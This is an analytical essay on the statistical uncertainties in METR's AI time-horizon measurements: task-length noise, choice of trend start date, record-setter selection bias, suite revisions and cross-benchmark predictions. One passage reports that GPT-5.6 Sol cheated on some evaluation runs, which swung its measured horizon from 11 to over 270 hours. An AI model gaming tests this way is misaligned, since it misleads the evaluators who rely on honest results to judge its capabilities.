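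The human times are another source of error. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For the lengths that its researchers had to estimate, the factor is four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no usable measured times. The share is higher among the longest tasks, which Cotra gave as a reason that recent measurements are noisier than those of 2025.

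Random errors in task lengths don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose several tasks really take eight hours. Some will be listed at 15 or 20 hours because the people who tried them were slow or the researchers guessed too high. The tasks with the longest listed times therefore include more overestimates than underestimates, so the measurement overstates the ability of a model that solves them.

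METR estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR couldn't remove the noise from the task lengths, so it added more by multiplying the lengths by random factors. It fitted the curve to 200 such data sets at each noise level and recorded how the horizon changed. Doubling the variance of the noise raised Opus 4.6's horizon by about 57% on average. Extrapolating this relation back to zero noise lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

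This adjustment is rough because it extends a relation beyond the data. Adding the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR concludes that noisy task lengths could account for 25–40% of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under the standard curve, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. With a shared β the adjustment is only 6%, which suggests that most of the bias comes from noise flattening the curve. The curves gave noticeably different horizons before the adjustment, but the four for which it worked gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes afterwards.

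A cruder check, capping every task's length at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths don't cause the high estimates.

### Models beyond the end of the suite

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

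The interval for Mythos Preview converts to a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings, less than the 0.95 for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was harder to measure. The narrower interval isn't evidence of a better measurement, because a bootstrap only resamples existing tasks and can't show how a model would do on 50-hour tasks when the suite has none. A forecaster should enter this measurement as a lower limit. If the true horizon is longer than 16 hours, entering exactly 16 would make the trend look slower than it was.

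When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, a wider range than the whole 95% interval for Opus 4.6. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, but the run itself is not evidence for either assumption. More runs would not resolve this uncertainty unless the model stopped cheating, so a bootstrap standard deviation cannot capture it. It would be better to fit the trend separately under each scoring rule and report all the results.

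The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm about models outgrowing the suite was misplaced, because Mythos Preview had outgrown it only at 50% success and there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right that there is room left, since even Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, well inside the range that the suite covers.

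However, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) noted in January that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on hard tasks it passes only a fifth of the time. The choice of curve also affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. Using the 80% horizon reduces the problem at the top of the suite but makes the estimate more sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

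### Which errors tilt the line

As with a task suite that is too easy, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope. The table compares such an error with corrections to the newest model in the five-model fit. The last three rows change only Opus 4.6's horizon.

| Correction | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 109 days |
| Every horizon divided by 2.3 | 109 days |
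| Opus 4.6 at 9 h (no failures on tasks under 15 minutes) | 121 days |
| Opus 4.6 at 7 h 38 min (noise adjustment) | 128 days |
| Opus 4.6 at 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 131 days |

Dividing every horizon by 2.3 is by far the largest correction. It lowers each model's horizon by 1.2 doublings, which doesn't change the slope but would delay forecasts by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months. The three corrections to Opus 4.6 alone are smaller, but each is enough to remove the speed-up relative to the four-model line's 120-day doubling time.

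Changing only Opus 4.6 is a fair approximation. METR found that the failures on short tasks did not substantially affect any other model, and that noisy task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. If the noise also raised Opus 4.5's horizon, correcting both models would lengthen the doubling time further. The approximation is a little rougher when only the private tasks are used, because leaving out the public ones changed the other models' horizons by up to 10%.

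ErnestScribbler's reanalysis tests this argument for human times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The errors in human times were evidently similar enough across models to affect mostly the trend's level. Moss similarly concluded that differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length shift the trend's level and change forecast dates by no more than about a year.

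METR believes all its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does such work every day. This doesn't change the slope either, as long as it lengthens the times for short and long tasks by the same factor.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, their times would be too short for a typical professional, and the long tasks would be harder than their listed lengths suggest. Suppose this bias is zero for one-hour tasks and grows steadily with each doubling of length, until a task listed at 12 hours would take a typical professional 24. In the five-model fit, the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 would then be 4.6 doublings instead of 3.6, and the doubling time would be about 85 days instead of 109. The size of the bias in this example is made up, and ErnestScribbler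 has asked METR for the data needed to measure it. Overestimates among the longest tasks have the opposite effect on the slope, so even the direction of the net error is unclear.

Nguyen and Fithian's results concern a different part of the range. Because of the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes, their method gives noticeably different horizons for models whose METR horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, their curves and METR's are nearly the same. The effect on a forecast depends on where the trend line starts. A line that begins with GPT-4 in 2023 has several of these uncertain points at its start, while the five-model line begins above the flat stretch.

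They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart thus seems to measure ability well even where its minutes and hours are doubtful, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The slope is more reliable as a rate of improvement on METR's tasks than as a rate of growth in task length measured in human time.

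Their finding also makes forecasts beyond the suite's task lengths less reliable. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that take a week or a month. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length could make horizons jump, and a stretch where it rises steeply could stall them even if models improve as fast as before. Finding out would require longer tasks, which are the hardest to build and time. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

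### The gap between two models

Opus 4.5's interval extends up to about 12 hours and Opus 4.6's extends down to 5, so the two overlap widely. METR may still be able to tell the models apart, because it runs the bootstrap separately for each model, which doesn't account for the error they share. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, both horizons rise, and much of this shared error cancels when a forecaster subtracts one horizon from the other.

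With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in doublings and a correlation r between the two errors, the standard deviation of the gap is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂)

The errors in the measured horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.95 doublings, and the measured gap between the models is 1.17 doublings. If the errors were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of 1.09 doublings, so it would be about one standard deviation from zero. If their correlation were 0.8, the standard deviation would be 0.61 doublings and the gap would be nearly two standard deviations from zero. These correlations are illustrative. A forecaster can avoid guessing the correlation by drawing the same tasks for both models in each round of the bootstrap, recording the difference between their horizons, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. METR publishes the raw data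 needed for this.

The same calculation matters for the slope, which depends only on differences between models, so treating every model's error as independent can make a trend look less certain than it is. Accounting for the correlation helps less when models differ greatly in ability, because their errors are probably less correlated. An unusually easy 20-hour task can add hours to Opus 4.6's horizon but has almost no effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, since a model with a one-hour horizon would probably fail the task anyway. Using the same tasks also didn't keep the RE-Bench results from affecting the comparison with Opus 4.5, because one model gained far more than the other from the same five tasks.

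## Which models, start date and task set the fit uses

Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the four 2025 models shortened the fitted doubling time by 11 days. The doubling times METR published in January 2026, before that model's release, differ from one another by far more than that. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
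| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On TH1.1, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. With a 2023 start, switching from TH1 to TH1.1 cuts the doubling time by a fifth.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extending the three TH1.1 rates from there to the end of 2026 gives horizons of 22, 45 and 122 hours. Cotra got somewhat less than 20 hours from the trend since 2019, then raised that to 24 hours for her January median because the recent pace might have been faster. If she had fully adopted the rate since 2024, her median would have been about five times as high.

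### Where the line starts

Seven models are enough to show why the start date matters so much. On TH1.1, METR measured 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The other four are the 2025 models from the five-model fit, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes to Opus 4.5 at 320. A line through all seven has a doubling time of 131 days. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the doubling time is 90 days, and with only the 2025 models it is 120. The 131-day and 90-day results are each within two days of METR's own.

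Horizons rose by only half a doubling in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. They then doubled every 80 days over the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total of 3.6 doublings, and every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5. A trend line fitted from 2024 starts just before the steepest stretch, which one fitted from 2025 misses. A commenter under *METR time horizons* saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, which stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly to o3 and then returned to the earlier slope.

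Start dates are also easy to mix up. *METR time horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for 2024–2025 and three months for 2025 alone. These look like METR's figures for the periods starting in 2023 and 2024, with each start date given a year too late.

The next table adds Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, to each of the three lines.

| Line starts in | Leverage of Opus 4.6 | Gain | Surprise (doublings) | Doubling time before and after |
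|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.16 | +0.78 | 131 → 125 days |
| 2024 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 90 → 91 days |
| 2025 | 0.58 | 0.77 | +0.41 | 120 → 109 days |

A later start date increases leverage, as expected. It also changes the surprise and can reverse its sign. Opus 4.6 was far above the line that starts in 2023 and almost exactly on the line that starts in 2024. (Its estimate before the March correction, about fourteen and a half hours, would have been 0.14 doublings above the 2024 line instead of below it.) Two people who disagreed in February 2026 about whether Opus 4.6 had beaten the trend could both have been right if their charts started in different years.

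### Choosing the start after seeing the newest point

A forecaster who picks the start date after looking at the chart will tend to find a speed-up even when there isn't one. Suppose developers release one model every three months, the true trend is a steady three doublings a year, and each reading misses the trend by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The standard error of the fitted slope is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the sum of the release dates' squared distances from their average. That is 0.17 doublings a year for a line through the last 12 models, 0.48 for the last six and 0.89 for the last four.

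Each of the three lines has the right slope on average. But if the forecaster fits all three and reports the steepest, the average result is about 3.4 doublings a year, a doubling time of 107 days instead of the true 122. This happens because the slopes of the short lines are often far off, and the forecaster keeps a short line only when it is too steep. The 15-day bias is larger than the effect of Opus 4.6 on any line in the table.

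A high newest reading can influence the choice of start date without anyone intending it, because it makes the chart look bent and the apparent bend looks like the place to start a new line. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* fitted the last six months of models after METR added Opus 4.6, and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. Starting from 12 hours in February, that rate implies a time horizon of nearly 300 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the press account of METR's November results, Astra's time horizon is about a working week.

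There is still a good case for starting late. *METR time horizons* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three metrics. A plausible cause is that developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the pace changed, a line fitted from 2019 averages the current rate with an outdated one. The oldest points are also hard to compare with the rest, because METR's TH1.1 line since 2019 uses TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not re-test those models on the new suite, partly because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

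The first objection to a line fitted since 2024 is that it depends heavily on the newest models, which are the worst measured. METR also gave no confidence interval for its 89-day estimate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." From the interval for Opus 4.6, Lee concluded that nobody could yet say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

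A real speed-up might not last, either. *METR time horizons* predicted that it would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing and could no longer grow so fast. The speed-up may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth metric showed no comparable speed-up, though it had too little early data to reveal one reliably.

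A late start seems right for forecasting the next few releases, because evidence beyond METR's chart also points to a change around 2024. The argument that the fast pace is temporary matters more for a forecast several years ahead, which should give some probability to the line fitted from an earlier date. Forecasters should fix the start date before they see the new model's result, and justify it by something other than the shape of the chart, such as a known change in how developers train models. Formal tests for a change of pace also have to account for the search over dates.

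### Counting only the record-setters

Trends in AI capability usually describe the frontier, so they leave out models that weren't state of the art when they were released. METR classes 17 of the 33 models measured on TH1 as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1. Leaving out the rest makes sense if the aim is to predict the best available model, but because models qualify by their measured horizon, a measurement error upwards helps a model get included.

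Suppose three developers release equally able models in the same month, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Because the models are equally able, the highest reading is the one with the most favorable error. The highest of three independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the record will be on average 0.42 doublings too high. If all three models really have a four-hour horizon, the chart will typically show a record of about five hours and twenty minutes. The bias is 0.28 doublings with two models and 0.58 with five.

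If the number of contenders and the measurement error stay the same, every record is too high by about the same amount. The line is then too high but has the right slope. The slope is wrong if either of them changes over time:

- Suppose one developer was at the frontier at the start of a three-year line and five are there at the end. The bias grows from zero to 0.58 doublings, which adds 0.19 doublings a year. A true doubling time of 122 days would look like 114.
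- The standard deviations calculated from METR's intervals are 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.95 for Opus 4.6. If each had been the best of three equal contenders, measured equally well, the bias would have grown by 0.43 doublings in under a year.

Both examples treat the models' errors as independent, which overstates the bias, because an error shared by all the models doesn't affect which one ranks first. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the bias would be less than half as big, and the 0.42 doublings would fall to 0.19.

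Records also can never go down, so a new model that scores below the current record doesn't appear on the chart. If measurement error inflated a record, slightly better models may stay off the chart for a while, because they have to beat that error as well as the record-holder's ability. A slowdown in progress therefore first shows up as a gap at the end of the chart, which the fitted line doesn't take into account.

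OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, the same day as Opus 4.6. According to *AGI Progress Journal*, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 390 minutes, slightly below the 394 minutes of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025 (both figures predate the March correction). GPT-5.2 had set a record, and adding it to the five-model fit gives a doubling time of 111 days. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex as well lengthens this to 121 days, about the same as before Opus 4.6 was included. A fit that uses only record-setting models includes the high reading from 5 February, Opus 4.6, but leaves out the low one, GPT-5.3-Codex.

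A safer rule is to take each leading developer's best model in every period, whatever it scores, and fit one line through all of them. The slope then no longer depends on which model scored high by luck. The line will be below the frontier, but a forecaster can add the average gap back at the end.

### Models that nobody tested or released

Evaluators choose which models to test before anyone fits a trend. METR prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In early September 2026, its chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

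Leaving out models at random makes a trend less precise but doesn't bias it, while leaving out models that seem unimpressive biases it in the same way as keeping only record-setting models. Leaving out the strongest models has the opposite effect and makes the trend look too flat. This can happen with METR's data because METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts, which is hardest to get for the strongest models because they pass nearly every task.

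An estimate of how much a trend has sped up can depend on whether it includes unreleased models. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reported that Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR attributed the difference to new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

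dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart on LessWrong with public models only, with Opus models only, and with only the largest model family at each date. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, which dprkay took to mean that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, counting both gives that generation twice the weight, although the scores in each pair differ by less than two points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Allowing for a jump at Claude Mythos, dprkay found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well.

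The start date also affects estimates of a speed-up, because a speed-up is the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one, and the earlier slope depends on where its fit starts. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If so, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

### Measuring the old models again

When METR replaced the TH1 task set with TH1.1 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were largely the same. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also revised the definition or human time of 53 others, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. That left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged.

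The table shows the six models from 2023 and 2025 that have a horizon on both suites and were at or near the frontier. The last column is each model's share of the change in the slope of a line through all six. That share depends on how far the model's horizon moved between suites and how far its release date is from the average release date of the six.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Share of the change in slope |
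|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 33% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 5% |

The line through these six models has a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons. This 35-day difference nearly matches METR's 34-day revision, even though the six-model line includes no new models. Remeasurement can therefore explain almost all of the revision.

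Nearly three-quarters of the drop in doubling time from re-testing comes from the two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by about two and five minutes. Five minutes would be negligible for a model with a 12-hour horizon, but a fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 is 1.2 doublings on a logarithmic scale. It also comes at the early end of the trend line, where a change has more effect on the slope. If METR had re-tested only the two GPT-4 versions, the doubling time would still have fallen to 145 days.

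The new software for running the tests had less effect. METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, some horizons changed noticeably, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 122 minutes to 164 and o3 from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, the two systems gave very similar horizons for all three models METR compared. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes.

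METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different trend. The 131 days is just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR points out that the two suites share many of theirs. Overlapping suites should agree more closely than independent ones.

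A forecaster can separate the two kinds of change by computing three fits: the old models on the old suite, the same models on the new suite, and the old and new models together on the new suite. The difference between the first two comes from remeasurement, so only the difference between the last two is evidence about recent progress. *AGI Progress Journal* left out the second fit when it reported in February 2026 that METR's doubling time since 2023 had fallen by 43 days, from 165.3 to 122.6. On the new suite, TH1.1, the doubling time was 130.8 days before the new models were added. About 35 of the 43 days therefore came from the change of suite, and about eight from Opus 4.6 and the other newly added models.

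The 35-day revision still matters for a forecast. If TH1.1 is the better suite, as METR believes, 131 days was a better estimate of the trend all along. But the revision doesn't show that the trend sped up in early 2026, or support a high reading from the newest model.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that combines TH1.1 with a new suite, TH2. METR estimates that some of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

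The reported doubling time of about 3.6 months is 110 days. Newsroom America gives four months, or 122 days, for the original plot. The tasks changed as well as the models, so the difference doesn't show that progress has sped up by a tenth. The comparison between TH1 and TH1.1 has the same problem.

Switching task suites partway through a trend can change the fitted slope even when the models' true rate of improvement stays the same. Suppose 12 models are released three months apart, with a true doubling time of 122 days. An evaluator measures the first eight on the old suite and the last four on a new one that overstates horizons by half a doubling. The fitted doubling time is then 113 days, which accounts for three-quarters of the apparent speed-up from four months to 3.6. An offset of this size is realistic, since GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 0.63 doublings between TH1 and TH1.1.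 If the new suite understated horizons instead, it would hide a real acceleration.

Detecting an offset between the two suites requires measuring some of the same models on both. These models must be strong enough to complete some of the new long tasks but weak enough to fail some of the old ones, and few are. Linking the suites through only a few models introduces a sizeable error that affects every later point equally. Anyone using the 3.6-month figure can learn more from how well the suites agree on their shared models than from how well the joined line fits, because a line can fit closely even when the points are all half a doubling too high.

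The fit depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The more work of this kind a suite contains, the lower the models' horizons will be. The slope could also be lower if training improves models faster on work that a computer can check than on work that needs judgement.

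*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's website, argues that this has already happened. Using data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, it finds that real work is messier, and the tasks AI completes are much shorter, than benchmarks suggest. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying METR's doubling time to research work in general. It is weaker evidence about the rate itself, because June to October covers little more than one doubling at METR's pace. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

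## Checking the new reading against other benchmarks

Resampling METR's tasks can't show how a model would do on different ones, but other benchmarks can. A model should do unusually well on those too if its high score reflects real ability, but not if the score came from a lucky draw of tasks.

Scores from two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, even when both are time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimated horizons from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using language models' guesses of how long people would need. Those horizons double about every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but they are almost four times as long as METR's. METR also found similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields of work. It is therefore better to measure how far a model is above or below the trend on each benchmark, and to convert that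 distance to a common unit such as months of progress.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025

METR posted its first result for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes, the highest at the time, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes in METR's later table. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was 0.74 doublings ahead at 50% success and 0.25 doublings behind at 80%.

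A forum commenter argued that people were reading too much into the 289 minutes, and used Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models to work out what Opus 4.5 should have scored. The commenter took the rate of improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, assumed that Opus improved equally fast from Opus 4, and calculated when Opus would have reached Opus 4.5's actual score.

Sonnet's time horizon on METR's tasks rose from 75 to 122 minutes in 130 days, a rate of one doubling every 185 days. Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes, so at that rate a successor released 186 days later should have reached about 173 minutes. Reaching 289 minutes would have taken another 138 days. The commenter repeated this calculation for four other measures.

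| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected pace |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 4.5 months ahead |
| Share of METR's tasks solved | 2.4 months ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) | about a week behind |
| METR's 80% horizon | about a month behind |

A model 1.3 months ahead would have had a 50% horizon of about 200 minutes. The commenter settled on 190 to 210 minutes, well inside METR's interval, and attributed the rest of the 289 minutes to chance.

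Comparing a model with its predecessors on each benchmark is sensible, but the expected pace here came from only two Sonnet models. Changing the software METR used was enough to raise its estimate of Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164. With the higher estimate, Sonnet's horizon doubled every 115 days. At that pace, Opus 4.5 should have reached 263 minutes, so its 289 was only half a month ahead. This calculation mixes results from two sets of software, but when METR reran Opus 4.5 on the new software, it got 270 minutes, which is even closer to the prediction. Most of the apparent anomaly in Opus 4.5's result therefore depended on one uncertain estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

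The five measures also overlap. Three come from the same METR runs, and both horizons come from one fitted curve. The low 80% horizon was therefore a reason to look at the curve more closely, but it was not independent evidence about the model.

In January 2026, METR remeasured Opus 4.5 on its larger suite and got 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. This was higher than the first estimate and put 200 minutes at roughly the tenth percentile. But GPT-5's horizon rose by much more on the new suite, so Opus 4.5's lead over it shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. The commenter seems to have been wrong about the number of minutes but right that the first result exaggerated the model's lead, and the lead matters more for the slope of a trend.

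The odd gap between the two horizons mostly disappeared after the March correction. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's corrected figures as 293 minutes at 50% success and 49 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon ended up almost where it started, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The 80% horizon was the less stable of the two, although many readers in December had taken it as a reason to distrust the 50% horizon.

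These results don't settle how capable Opus 4.5 was, because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR's rerun on the old suite came within 7% of the first result, although both intervals had upper limits about twelve times their lower limits, so two estimates can agree closely while both remain very uncertain. An independent check would need new tasks of similar length.

### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

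A forecaster with scores for several models can also fit a line that converts benchmark results into time horizons. Epoch AI did this with its index in December 2025. According to a news summary by Mordi, the fit had an R² of 0.92 and predicted horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro.

In February 2026, a forum user tried the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published its results for them. The user added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data and re-estimated every model's capability from ten benchmarks of reasoning and agentic work. They then regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on capability, using eight models from 2025, starting with o3, and giving the strongest model twice the weight of the weakest.

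Of the new models, GPT-5.3-Codex had only three published scores and Opus 4.6 only four. They shared one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which they scored 65% and 63%. The regression still put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles which the regression estimated to be the hardest benchmark. The author distrusted this result, suspecting that both developers had published mainly their best scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

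Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting with these scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had an ARC-AGI-2 score, and raised the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a SWE-Bench Pro score. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a predicted 11 hours. Nobody had retested either of the older models. Because each model had so few scores, its estimate depended heavily on how other models had done.

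The table compares Epoch AI's three predictions and the forum author's two guesses with METR's figures after the March correction, as Donahue lists them.

| Model | Predicted | METR's reading | METR's reading minus prediction (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | +0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | +0.46 |
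| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | −0.50 |

Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of its three models, but it came last in METR's results. The change of suite may partly explain why the estimates were too high or too low, but not why the order was reversed. One of the forum author's two guesses was too high and the other too low by nearly the same factor, so their geometric mean, 8.5 hours, is close to that of METR's measurements, 8.4 hours. With only two models, that may be luck, but the pattern is what one would expect from general benchmarks, which can show roughly where the frontier is more easily than they can separate models released in the same month.

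The refit missed by more on the model that had prompted it. It predicted a horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model's horizon is about six hours in METR's data, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Two predictions for Claude Mythos Preview show why a good fit to past models is a poor guide to accuracy at the frontier. Donahue fitted 14 models released since late 2024, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Its fit had an R² above 0.99, and it predicted 40.3 hours. The predictions are 1.3 doublings apart, and both fall within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

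R² is high in such fits because the models' time horizons differ so much. Donahue's full set runs from 4 minutes to 12 hours, more than seven doublings, so an error of half a doubling barely lowers R². The estimate for a model beyond the range of the data also depends on the shape of the curve. Fitted to all 19 of Donahue's models, a straight line gave 15.9 hours for Mythos Preview, a quadratic gave 27.1 and a cubic gave 7.7.

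Selective or inflated scores are another possible source of error. Donahue cites earlier work that compared 180 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were 1.1 percentage points higher on average than independent ones. That gap is small, but the comparison covers only the benchmarks that developers chose to report.

### Combining two readings

Once a prediction from other benchmarks has a standard deviation, a forecaster can combine it with METR's reading. The standard rule weights each by its precision, which is one over the square of its standard deviation. For readings y₁ and y₂ on the base-2 logarithmic scale, with independent errors,

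combined reading = (y₁/s₁² + y₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

and the standard deviation of the result is 1/√(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

In December 2025, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. If the commenter's estimate of 200 minutes has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, close to the typical miss in the table of predictions, then METR's reading gets 31% of the weight. The combined estimate is 224 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.50 doublings. Adding METR's reading to the commenter's estimate therefore reduces the standard deviation by a sixth.

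However, the errors were probably not independent. The commenter's 200 minutes started from METR's reading for Opus 4, which had faced the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks would have made both figures too high. If the errors have a correlation r, the best weight for METR's reading is

(s₂² − r · s₁ · s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂)

where s₁ belongs to METR and s₂ to the prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, METR's weight falls to 14%. The combined estimate is 211 minutes and its standard deviation is 0.59, barely below the 0.60 of the prediction alone. The shared error has removed about nine-tenths of what METR's reading added.

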